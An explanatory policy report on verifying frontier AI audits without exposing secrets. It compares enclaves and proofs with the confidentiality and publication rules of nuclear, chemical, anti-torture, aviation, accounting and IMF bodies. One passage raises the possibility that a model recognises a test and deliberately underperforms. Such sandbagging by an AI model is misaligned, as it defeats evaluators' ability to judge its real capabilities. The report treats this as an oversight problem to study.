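A hash can show that a file is unchanged, but an auditor often wants to know how a secret model performs on a secret test. The test can be run in a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a protected part of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded.

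Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working example in *Attestable Audits*. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. The enclave then starts, creates an encryption key and attests to its own software. Once the developer and the auditor have both checked the attestation, the developer sends its encrypted model to the enclave and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall result and signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log. A customer can later check that the model answering her questions has the same hash as the tested model.

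The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The uncompressed version cost $0.12 for the same number of tokens on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The compressed version was also less accurate, answering 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Schnabl and colleagues thought that graphics processors with enclave features could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

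They also reported in 2025 that such protection did not extend to models spread over several graphics processors, as frontier models are. That has changed, since *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between the chips. Cloud companies already sell enclaves for running models, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the method as close to practical.

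Use in audits is less advanced. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has tried mutually secret evaluations with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues say these covered only small systems not in commercial use. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still called the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial".

An enclave also requires everyone to trust the company that made the hardware and holds the signing key. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But then breaking any one of the enclaves is enough to leak the model. Choosing between one manufacturer and several would be especially hard for China and the United States, since neither is likely to trust hardware that the other could have altered. The UN Scientific Advisory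 Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that enclaves can already support some checks but are unlikely to withstand every state's capabilities.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a manufacturer. It shows mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Calder could publish a hash of its model and a hash of the hacking test, then publish a proof that the hashed model solved 31 of the 40 tasks in the hashed test. Anyone could check the proof, including a government that trusted neither Calder nor the auditors.

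These proofs currently require far too much computation for frontier models. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls the computation they require "prohibitive". Researchers are developing proofs of narrower properties, such as fairness, but Brundage and colleagues think these need more research before they are practical at scale. An audit body founded in the next few years could not rely on having them.

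### Checking what a data centre has done

Enclaves and proofs can confirm a developer's claim about a model it has declared, but states would also want to know whether the developer had trained another in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not been peer reviewed, divides the problem into four checks. These are whether the declared models and outputs came from the declared computation, whether they have the properties the developer claims, whether all work at known data centres is accounted for, and whether there are any large hidden data centres. A cheat would look for the weakest check, so strength in one cannot make up for a gap in another.

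Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, and found six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and attest to their own work | Some features are common, but a determined state could probably get round them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
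| Sensors, such as power meters | Inspectors compare measurements with declared work and re-run part of it | Needs research, sensors and a trusted set of computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Auditors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | States use their own spies and intercepted communications | In use for other agreements, but hard for third parties to check |

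The technical layers protect secrets to different degrees. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a tamper-proof power meter can verify how much energy a chip uses but not what the chip is computing. This protects a hospital whose records are in the same building, but it also means that an inspector who sees an unexplained surge can't tell from the meter what the chip was doing. Devices that reveal more would have to sit inside or next to the chips. The experts the board consulted disagreed widely about whether such hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

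The board also suggests neutral data centres, which rival states would build and guard together for sensitive computations. An audit body needn't wait for any of this. Scher and Thiergart argued that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, and inspectors can already count chips. Relying on physical access would, however, require states to let foreigners see more.

### What a proof leaves undecided

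Even if all these methods worked perfectly, and Calder could prove publicly that its model had solved exactly 31 of the 40 hacking tasks, the proof would not show whether the tasks resembled the attacks that threaten hospitals or power companies. Nor would it show whether the model had recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, or whether the testers should have asked about biology instead. Scher and Thiergart warned that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, even with perfect security, because the science of evaluation is so young.

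Baker and colleagues also point out that a state can confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit without knowing whether the limit makes anyone safer. Someone has to decide whether 31 tasks is too many, and on whose behalf to accept the risk. Calder's board minute records one such decision. The auditors could assess it only by reading the minute and asking the directors what they knew, because no enclave could have checked it.

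## How do nuclear and chemical inspectors protect secrets?

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have handled military and industrial secrets for decades under written rules, and an audit body could copy many of those rules. The chemical rules are easier to study because the main ones are in the Chemical Weapons Convention itself. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the chemical inspectors, has since added a long policy on how to apply them.

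### What chemical inspectors may record

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the convention, starts by limiting what the organisation collects. The organisation may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job, and must specify that minimum as precisely as possible. Documents that matter only for inspecting one plant, such as its plans, can stay locked up there. Where possible, staff should store data in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

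Inspectors may not record anything they learn by chance that is unrelated to compliance. This rule does little harm at a chemical plant, but it would work badly in an AI audit. An auditor checking how Calder, the fictional developer, monitors its agents might notice that someone has been copying model weights to an outside server. If the treaty covered only monitoring, she could not record that. An AI treaty would need an exception for serious dangers outside the audit's scope.

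### Who decides what is secret

When a state gives the OPCW information about itself, it can designate that information as confidential. The OPCW's director-general can do the same if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage the state or the working of the convention. Under the policy as adopted in OPCW (2017), staff and states then choose one of three levels of confidentiality, based on how much damage disclosure would do and how much it would help someone else, such as a competitor.

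| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples in the policy | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would harm the interests of a state or company, or the convention's credibility | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters | A summary of the year's audits |
| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports; unpublished details of production processes | The full audit report on one developer |
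| Highly protected | Would cause serious damage | Chemical samples and their analysis; site plans; customer lists | Reward settings; questions from a biology test |

The classification criteria are uniform, but the state that supplies the information applies them and makes the final decision. It may also set an expiry date. Otherwise the classification lasts indefinitely, and nobody can lower or remove it without the state's written consent. Even declassified information needs separate approval before it can be made public. This rule, that whoever supplied information decides whether it may be passed on, is called originator control. A handbook by OPCW (2008) applies it to unclassified information too, so the organisation needs a state's consent to publish anything the state has sent it.

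Otherwise, the public gets only general information about how the convention is working, in line with member states' decisions. If an audit body adopted the same default, Calder's email telling staff to skip a safety test could stay secret for as long as the host state wished. The policy suggests that states review old classifications from time to time but doesn't require them to agree to any change.

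A state may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. This rule has some force because a document's classification level determines how carefully people must handle it, not who may read it. A state can keep its chemical declarations from the public, but other member states, including its rivals, routinely receive them. Members also receive general reports on verification results and any other data they need to be assured that the others are complying. The policy calls this an "unquestionable need to know", and it applies at all three classification levels.

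An AI treaty should copy this. Its members could agree in advance on a list of facts that every government receives about each audit, such as which models the auditors examined, what access they were refused, and which serious findings the developer has not yet dealt with. Host states would find it harder to withhold a fact that embarrassed them if they had accepted the list before anyone knew what the audits would find.

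Legislators would still depend on their governments for confidential information. The OPCW's policy lets governments pass it to "authorised entities" concerned with the operation of the convention, which might or might not include a parliamentary committee. Every government that receives a document must protect it according to its confidentiality level and, if the OPCW asks, explain how it does so.

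### Rules for staff

Each post at the OPCW has a written description of the access to confidential files it requires, and no staff member may read a file merely because of rank. Access to the most sensitive files needs written authorisation case by case. The organisation keeps a record of every time someone consults a confidential document. Staff appraisals must consider how well each employee has protected secrets.

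A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to read confidential information about activities on its territory. For inspectors, notice of their proposed appointment meets this requirement. An audit body would need to clear a pool of auditors well before any incident, because logs could disappear during a 30-day wait.

Employees sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their time at the organisation and the five years after they leave. A separate clause with no end date forbids former employees to disclose confidential information, so the duty of secrecy outlasts the agreement. Five years of secrecy might be enough for most of Calder's training methods, but not for a working method of growing a pathogen.

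If a state alleges a breach of confidentiality, the OPCW's director-general must promptly open an investigation. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can hear the case. These penalties did not stop internal documents about the OPCW's Douma investigation from reaching the press. The organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company whose process leaked could not expect compensation from it. Frontier developers would surely object to that clause, since a leaked training method could be worth far more than the audit body's annual budget. Member states could offer a compensation fund, though they would have to decide how to value a secret.

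The 2008 handbook set strict physical precautions. Diplomats delivered confidential documents by appointment, in a particular room at headquarters, in front of two members of staff. The handbook asked states not to send them by email, post, courier or fax. For meetings, each member state got one copy of a confidential document, and staff could not make another. These rules would work for a 60-page audit report but would be unworkable for the volume of records that METR and Redwood had to examine at OpenAI.

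### The Confidentiality Commission

The convention also provides for a commission to settle disputes about secrecy. According to the OPCW, the commission has 20 members, who serve in a personal capacity for up to three two-year terms. Each needs relevant expertise, for instance in data security, the chemical industry or international law. Those elected in 2023 included nationals of China, Iran, Russia, Ukraine and Britain.

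The commission can hear breach disputes involving both a state and the organisation, disputes between two states that choose to use it, and anything the conference of member states refers to it. A company cannot bring a case itself. If the audit body leaked Calder's secrets, Calder would have to persuade its host state to complain, and the state might prefer to use the leak as leverage in another dispute.

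It is hard to tell how well the commission would handle a serious case. OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists reports of its first two meetings, in 1997 and 1998, and several versions of its rules, but no ruling on a dispute. States may have had no complaints, or they may have settled them privately.

### What the IAEA promises

The IAEA's rules are shorter and spread over three texts. Article VII.F of the agency's Statute, its founding treaty, forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The ban is subject to their responsibilities to the agency, so an inspector can still report a violation to her superiors.

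Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the template for nuclear inspection agreements, requires the International Atomic Energy Agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not give information from inspections to any state, organisation or person, except staff who need it for their work and the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states. Even they may receive only what the agency needs to share to carry out the agreement. The agency may publish summaries of the nuclear material under inspection if the board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

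Article 15 of the Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives nuclear inspectors wider access, requires a "stringent regime" to protect secrets. The regime must cover the handling of information, the terms of staff employment, and the response to breaches. The agency's board approves the regime and reviews it periodically. The article leaves the details to the agency and its board, whereas the chemical convention puts many of them in the treaty, where a parliament can read them before ratifying it.

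The two organisations also differ in what they tell other states. Members of the chemical convention see one another's declarations, while a nuclear declaration normally goes only to the IAEA, so other governments have to rely on the agency's conclusions. Developers and host states would probably prefer the nuclear arrangement. It would work for AI only if governments trusted the audit body's judgement, and that trust will take years to earn.

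### Restricted reports on Iran

The IAEA's board receives an annual report on the results of inspections worldwide, along with separate reports on countries of particular concern. The public gets a shorter annual statement of the agency's conclusions. The reports on Iran are restricted when they go to governments, but the board often releases them after discussing them.

The public rarely has to wait for the International Atomic Energy Agency to release its restricted reports, because they usually leak. When the agency circulated one on 31 May 2025, the Associated Press and other news agencies described it the same day, including the figure of 408.6 kilograms for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. For many years, journalists have obtained similar reports on Iran within hours, and research groups often post the full text. Outsiders usually can't prove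 who leaked a given report, but dozens of governments receive each one, and several of them want it to be public.

These leaks have done some good, since legislators and independent experts could examine the findings while governments were still deciding how to respond. They have also given governments some control over what the public learns and when. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document, said to come from Iran, with calculations of the power of a nuclear explosion. According to an article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the AP said that officials of a country critical of Iran's programme had leaked it to strengthen the case against Iran. People in Vienna speculated that the leakers wanted to prevent negotiations. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, would neither confirm nor deny that the agency knew of the document.

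Amano's silence was correct under the rules, but it left readers unable to tell whether the document was genuine. An audit body could avoid part of this problem by assuming that any report it sends to all its members will become public within a day. It would leave dangerous details out of the report and publish it officially when members receive it. A leak would then reveal little, and no government could choose which parts the press saw first.

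### Does secrecy buy cooperation?

Secrecy rules burden an organisation and shut out the public, so they need to bring in evidence that the organisation would not otherwise get. The best evidence that they do comes from *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the American political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson. The book starts from what they call the disclosure dilemma. A government that knows a rival is breaking the rules would gain by exposing it, but publication may reveal how the government found out, and the rival will adapt. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released aerial photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

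An organisation that can keep secrets can receive evidence privately, check it, and announce only its conclusion, so the holder of the evidence doesn't have to choose between publishing it and staying silent. After the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed procedures to protect intelligence, the United States shared material that helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

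Carnegie and Carson applied this argument to nuclear intelligence in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). The IAEA began to accept intelligence from members about one another in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. For the book's chapter on the subject, *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), Carnegie and Carson collected new data on the intelligence states gave the agency and analysed all known cases of states seeking nuclear weapons. They found that after the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

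The book also covers war crimes, trade disputes and foreign investment, and draws on data about 106 international organisations, according to a review in Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021). Almost half of them had some process for keeping information confidential.

The nuclear finding is plausible but hard to separate from other changes in the early 1990s. The Cold War had just ended, Iraq had frightened governments into taking inspections more seriously, and the agency was seeking broader powers. Any count of secret disclosures will also miss those that were never discovered. The number of suspected facilities could fall because states had abandoned them or learned to hide them better.

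It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to AI audits. Governments have an obvious reason to give the IAEA intelligence about their rivals, whereas an audit body would mostly need developers and host states to disclose information about themselves. One of the trade cases is a closer parallel. In 1998, Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry. Carnegie and Carson note in an early draft that the Canadian government withheld much of its information, even though some of it could have helped to clear Canada. A developer would face the same choice if its records would rebut an accusation but also reveal its methods, and it might well show them to auditors it trusted.

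States that supply confidential intelligence also gain influence over whom inspectors investigate. The review says that the United States shares the most with the IAEA, and that the agency has therefore scrutinised Iran more closely than Pakistan, an American ally. The comparison is a little unfair, because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency has far fewer rights there. But the danger is real for AI, because American intelligence agencies may know more about Chinese developers than anyone else outside China does. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers such sharing essential to verification despite the risks to both sides. An audit body could accept tips but never base a finding on a tip alone, and it could publish how many audits began with one.

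Carnegie and Carson go further in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, arguing that exposing violations often weakens international rules because it shows how common cheating is and makes each violation look more threatening to other states. Organisations might take this as a reason to keep violations quiet. This would be a poor basis for AI policy, since legislators who never hear of violations have no reason to strengthen the law.

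Their research supports having some kind of reliable confidentiality regime, but it does not show that secrecy must last indefinitely or that the supplier must control every release. According to the review, the book unfortunately contains little about how confidentiality systems differ, what they cost, or which work best. An audit body could therefore set expiry dates for secrecy without contradicting the evidence.

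### Iran's accusations in 2025

Iran has long accused the IAEA of leaking its secrets to its enemies, and the dispute became much worse in 2025. In June, Iranian media claimed to have documents showing that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom were later killed. Iran also accused inspectors of removing documents from a nuclear site without permission.

The agency, for its part, said in its report of 31 May that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Rafael Grossi, the director general, said publicly in June that this was incompatible with the spirit of cooperation. He defended the agency's impartiality and later said that its reports gave no grounds for a military attack. Public evidence does not establish that inspectors gave Iran's secrets to Israel, but outsiders can't rule it out because the files that might settle the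 question are confidential.

On 12 June, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing scientists. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the resulting law required the Supreme National Security Council to approve each inspection. The agency withdrew its remaining inspectors on 4 July. Some returned in late August, and in September the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. By November, inspectors had visited about a dozen sites, but not the bombed enrichment plants, and could no longer account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Iran then declared the Cairo agreement void after the board passed another critical resolution.

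The accusations of leaking were only one cause of this loss of access. Iran was at least as angry about the bombing, the board's resolution and the agency's refusal to condemn the attacks. But the accusations were hard for the agency to refute without disclosing its files, and they made it easier for Iranian politicians to present inspectors as spies.

An audit body could prepare for such an accusation better than the IAEA did. It could record every time somebody opened a file, as the OPCW does, and give each reader a slightly different copy. It could then often establish whether a leaked document came from its own staff. A small panel that both the host state and its rivals had accepted in advance could examine those records within days. Meanwhile, the host state could have the accused auditor replaced but would have to keep admitting the others. A government that wanted to end the audits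 could still ignore the panel, but it could no longer use an unanswered accusation as an excuse.

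## How have confidential findings become public elsewhere?

Nuclear and chemical inspectors give the inspected state a large say in what the public learns about it, but some other auditors have found ways to deal with a reluctant government or company. Europe's anti-torture committee needs a state's consent to publish a report but can denounce a state that refuses to cooperate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) kept its audits secret at first, then opened them in stages. The PCAOB, the American regulator of audit firms, gives a firm a year to fix certain faults and publishes any that remain. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) presumes that its reports on countries will be public.

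### The anti-torture committee's public statements

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) visits places where public authorities hold people, from prisons to psychiatric hospitals. It covers all 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation. Once the CPT has notified a government of a visit, Article 8 of the Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (1987) lets it enter any such place at any time, move around inside without restriction and interview detainees in private. It may also talk to anyone it thinks has relevant information, whereas OpenAI chooses which of its employees may speak to Apollo Research. A government can object to a visit only in exceptional circumstances, for example on grounds of national defence, and must then help to find another arrangement.

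Under Article 11, the committee's reports, what it learns on a visit and its later discussions with the government are all confidential. The committee must publish a report, with the government's comments, whenever the government asks. Article 10 lets the committee make a public statement if a government "fails to co-operate or refuses to improve the situation". The committee must first hear the government's views, and two-thirds of its members must agree. A government can therefore keep a bad report secret indefinitely, provided that it cooperates and acts on the recommendations.

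The committee has made 12 such statements since its first visits in 1990. The CPT's *Public statements* page lists 11, the latest on Azerbaijan in July 2024, and the twelfth is the CPT's *Public statement concerning the Russian Federation* (2024), made that November. Five of the 12 concern Russia, two each concern Turkey and Bulgaria, and one each concerns Greece, Belgium and Azerbaijan. By comparison, the committee had made 569 visits by November 2026, according to the CPT's *Preventing torture in Europe*.

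Even the threat of a statement may have some effect. The University of Exeter's HDRF blog describes statements as a last resort and notes that the committee's report for 2023 mentioned the procedure in connection with Lithuania and Greece. The committee has not issued a statement on either country since, and Lithuania now lets it publish every report automatically.

Most governments agree to publish. Going by the figures in the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026), the 46 member states had released about 96% of their reports by the end of 2025. Eighteen of them had authorised the committee to publish all future reports without asking again, and Britain and Latvia joined them in early 2026. The CPT's *Denmark agrees to automatic publication of reports* recommends the practice because it lets parliamentarians, judges and journalists take part in debates about the findings. The CPT says that one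 of its early rules also allows it to publish a whole report if the government publishes only part of it. An audit body should copy this defence against selective quotation, since a developer would otherwise be tempted to release only the flattering paragraphs.

But governments can take many years to consent. Turkey kept the report on the committee's first visit, in 1990, secret until 2007 (CPT, 2025). In October 2026 it released reports on visits made in 2018 and 2021 (CPT, 2026). Azerbaijan released six reports on a single day in 2018, including one on a visit in 2004. Even willing governments are fairly slow. Albania, which publishes automatically, took about seven months to publish a recent report, and Romania, which does not, took 16.

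### What followed the statements

The CPT issued its statement on Belgium in July 2017, after what it described as 12 years of complaints about how strikes by prison staff affected prisoners' living conditions. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, noted with satisfaction that Belgium had welcomed the statement and was preparing measures. But progress was slow, and some months later the Brussels Times' *Minimum service in prisons* reported that the Council of Europe was still deeply concerned because Belgium could not guarantee a minimum service during strikes. Belgium eventually created one. Cliquennois and Nederlandt, in *European monitoring of Belgian prison policy*, treat this as partial compliance with both the CPT's recommendations and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, so the change can't be credited to the statement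 alone.

Publication also made Belgium's earlier behaviour easier to study. *Slaves and statues* (2017) uses almost two decades of published exchanges between Belgium and the CPT to explore how officials deal with unwelcome findings. The CPT complains that some governments respond to evidence of ill-treatment by reciting the laws that forbid it. Developers could easily answer an audit the same way, by citing a policy their staff had ignored.

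The committee went further with Azerbaijan, attaching its full report on a 2022 visit to the CPT's *Public statement concerning Azerbaijan* in July 2024. The Azerbaijani government had cancelled talks with the committee that January, two days after the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly refused to accept the credentials of Azerbaijan's delegation. It then stopped replying, according to the University of Exeter's HDRF blog. The committee published the report because the issues were serious and included torture by law-enforcement officials, according to the CPT's *Council of Europe anti-torture Committee issues public statement on Azerbaijan*.

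In *Commentary by Aykhan Hajizada, Spokesperson of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2024), Azerbaijan's spokesman called this decision unprecedented and said the convention required his country's consent. His case was arguable, because Article 10 allows a public statement "on the matter", but only Article 11 provides for publishing a report, and it requires a request from the state. An AI treaty should state explicitly whether the audit report itself can be published if a state or developer does not cooperate. Azerbaijan admitted the committee again in September 2025, and the two sides held talks in Baku the following April, according to the CPT's *Council of Europe anti-torture Committee holds high-level talks in Azerbaijan* (2026). The report on a visit in 2020 is still confidential.

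Public statements have little effect on a government that no longer minds criticism, as Russia shows. The committee visited Russia 30 times between 1998 and 2021, but Russia agreed to publish only four reports, according to the Council of Europe. The CPT's *Council of Europe anti-torture Committee issues a public statement* (2024) suggested that Russia could show its commitment by releasing the other 23. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the public statement of the European Committee* (2024) denied any failure to cooperate and objected that Russia had no representative on the committee. Russia gave the required 12 months' notice in October 2025, and its withdrawal from the convention took effect on 1 November 2026. It had already left the Council of Europe in 2022, the year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the statements were probably not the main reason it withdrew.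 Its prisoners have now lost their only independent external inspectors, and most of the inspectors' findings remain secret.

### How air-safety audits became public

ICAO, which checks how well countries supervise their airlines, moved from secrecy to publication over about 18 years. Its first safety assessments, in 1996, were voluntary, and only the country concerned saw the results. Audits became mandatory in 1999, and other member states began to receive summaries. From 2005 they could read the full reports on a secure website. In March 2006 the heads of the world's civil aviation authorities agreed that the public should see results too. Countries could still keep their results secret, but ICAO would publish the names of those that had not consented to disclosure within two years.

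Today the public can look up a country's scores in eight areas, such as licensing and accident investigation. Each score is the percentage of ICAO's requirements that the country has put into practice. A low score suggests problems with the country's regulator, but it doesn't prove that a particular airline is dangerous.

ICAO has a separate procedure for urgent problems. It declares a "significant safety concern" when a country lets an airline or other licence-holder operate below minimum international standards, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. The country first gets about two weeks to respond. If the response doesn't resolve the concern, ICAO tells all other member states through its secure website. Since 2014, ICAO has also told the public if the country still hasn't resolved the concern after 90 days.

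Thailand went through this procedure the following year. ICAO's auditors found in January 2015 that the Thai authorities had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. That spring, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, after ICAO had told governments but before the public notice appeared in June. In December the United States downgraded its own rating of Thailand's safety oversight. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the notice in October 2017.

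The Thai case is good evidence that a notice can lead to reform, but most of the pressure came from other governments, which could keep Thai aircraft out of their airports. An audit body's notice about a weak AI regulator would need similar consequences to have the same effect. For example, governments might stop buying services from developers that the regulator supervises.

ICAO is much more cautious about disclosing the results of its security audits, which began in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. These audits examine matters such as passenger screening and access to aircraft. ICAO sends the full report to the audited state. Other member states can see a limited summary of how well that state has carried out the main requirements, and they learn of urgent concerns through a secure website. ICAO does not publish results for individual countries.

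The different treatment makes sense because of who might read the results. Travellers who learn that a country trains its safety inspectors badly can choose another airline, and nobody can easily use that information to crash a plane. But a terrorist who learns that an airport doesn't search catering trucks could use one to get in. An AI audit body could divide its findings the same way. A developer's failure to run a promised test resembles a safety finding, and an open route to its model weights resembles a security finding. Some faults belong to both categories. If a monitoring system is off because managers refused to pay for staff, the body could publish the managers' decision immediately and withhold the technical details until the developer has repaired the system.

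However, ICAO's security rules would be a poor template for handling findings that don't concern security. Developers and host states could describe almost any weakness in a frontier model as a security matter, since somebody might exploit it. If they could choose how to classify findings, they would soon restrict most of them.

### Twelve months to correct a fault

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) deals with companies directly. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits, then write a report in two parts.

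The public first part of an inspection report by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) describes audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence for its opinion, without naming the clients. The second part contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how partners supervise staff or whether the firm accepts clients it can't audit properly. Under section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, these criticisms stay private if the firm addresses them "to the satisfaction of the Board" within 12 months of the report. Otherwise the PCAOB publishes them. If the board decides that the firm has not done enough, the firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, to review that decision.

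In practice, publication can take much longer than 12 months. The PCAOB inspected Deloitte in 2007 and issued its report in May 2008, but did not publish the quality-control criticisms until October 2011, so investors read them more than four years after the work was done. Among other serious criticisms, the board said Deloitte's auditors relied too readily on what clients' managers told them. This was the first time the board had published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms. It published similar criticisms of PwC in 2013 and of KPMG in 2014.

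Some evidence suggests that audit firms have reason to fear publication. Albert Nagy, an accounting scholar, found in 2014 that firms lost clients after the PCAOB published criticisms of their quality controls. But his evidence comes mainly from small firms. Companies unhappy with one of the four largest firms have few alternatives, as do customers of frontier AI developers.

It is much harder to show that the rule improves audits. When a firm satisfies the board, the criticisms stay private permanently, so outsiders can't compare the fault with the remedy. After the rule had been in force for two decades, PCAOB inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so these figures make audits look worse than they are on average.

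In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The SEC then replaced most of the board, appointing a new chairman and several new members in January 2026. The effect of a publication deadline depends on who decides whether a firm has met it, and a new board could be easier to satisfy without any change in the law.

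An audit body could use the PCAOB's rule for faults that take time to repair, such as poor training or a confused chain of command. A year would be too long for most faults in frontier AI, because a developer could release several models before the deadline. Suppose auditors found that Calder, the fictional developer, routinely ignored alarms from its monitoring system. Under the rule, Calder could keep selling access to its models without telling customers and put off the changes until the last month of the year. The audit body could set a deadline of 30 or 60 days, and publish the fault even if Calder repaired it in time. Calder would still have a reason to hurry, because the published report would also record the repair.

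### The IMF's presumption of publication

The IMF sends economists to nearly every member country, normally once a year, to examine its economic policies. They write a report for the fund's executive board, which represents the member governments. These reports were secret until the late 1990s. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, when investors discovered how little they knew about several governments' finances, the fund began to publish reports with the country's consent. In 2004 it began to presume that countries would agree, and later it began to publish reports unless the government objected.

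A government may also ask for deletions, but only of text that is highly sensitive for financial markets or that reveals a policy the government has not yet announced. Market-sensitive text includes discussion of a weak bank or a possible change in the exchange rate. Political embarrassment is not a valid reason. If the deletions would make a report misleading, the managing director can recommend that the fund not publish it. This protects the fund's reputation but leaves readers without a report.

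Countries now release more than 90% of these reports, usually within weeks of the board's discussion. One reason may be that countries that keep them secret pay more to borrow. Rachel Glennerster and Yongseok Shin found that when emerging economies began publishing IMF reports or adopted related standards of openness around 2000, the extra interest they paid on their debt fell by 11% on average. Countries that expected good news may have been quicker to publish, although Glennerster and Shin tried to allow for this.

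Publication may also change what economists write. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the fund had failed to warn clearly of the 2008 financial crisis. It found that staff had been reluctant to challenge the authorities of large, rich countries and had sometimes censored themselves. Staff worried about contradicting powerful shareholders even in private, so publication was not the main problem. The auditors of a leading American or Chinese developer would face very similar pressure, and keeping their reports secret would not remove it.

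The presumption also has no effect when there is no report to publish. Argentina completed no consultation from 2006 to 2016, a period in which its government published unreliable inflation figures. The fund's founding treaty does contain a sanction of sorts. The board may, by a 70% majority of votes, publish a report on a country whose economic conditions seriously threaten other members' balance of payments. The fund is not known to have used this power, perhaps because it is hard to get so large a majority to vote against a fellow member.

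### Comparing the four rules

| Rule | When the public learns | Pressure to correct | Room to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent with a sanction (anti-torture committee) | When the state agrees; 7 and 16 months after two recent visits | Threat of a public statement | Almost unlimited for a state that keeps cooperating |
| Staged publication (ICAO safety audits) | Scores after the audit; urgent concerns 90 days after governments are told | Other countries may restrict flights | About three and a half months for urgent concerns |
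| Delayed release (PCAOB) | Faults in individual audits in the first report; quality-control criticisms after at least 12 months, if ever | Possible loss of clients | A year by law; more than three years for Deloitte |
| Presumed publication (IMF) | Usually within weeks of the board's discussion | Investors' reactions | A state can object or put off the consultation |

The IMF's rule is the quickest for ordinary findings, and ICAO's puts the most pressure on a country with an urgent problem. The PCAOB's gives a firm the clearest reason to fix problems, because doing so prevents publication. But the findings then stay secret permanently, which is too generous to the firm. Legislators and customers need to know that a developer had a serious fault even after the developer has fixed it, particularly if the same fault returns in its next model.

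Candour is harder to compare, because it involves both the people who talk to auditors and the auditors who write the report. To protect the people who talk, the anti-torture committee interviews detainees in private and may not publish their personal data without their express consent. Most of its reports still become public eventually, and many are very blunt. A prisoner who complains about a guard takes a greater risk than an engineer who complains about a manager, so if the committee can get useful testimony and publish its findings, an audit body should be able to do the same at a software company, with extra care in small teams.

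The European anti-torture committee's rule gives the inspected party the most room to delay publication. This concession may have been necessary in the 1980s, when governments were first agreeing to let foreigners inspect their prisons. An audit body might have to make a similar concession to persuade the United States or China to join. It could limit delays by asking each member to accept automatic publication when it ratifies the treaty. The European committee has needed more than three decades to persuade 20 governments, one at a time, to accept automatic publication.

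### From states to companies

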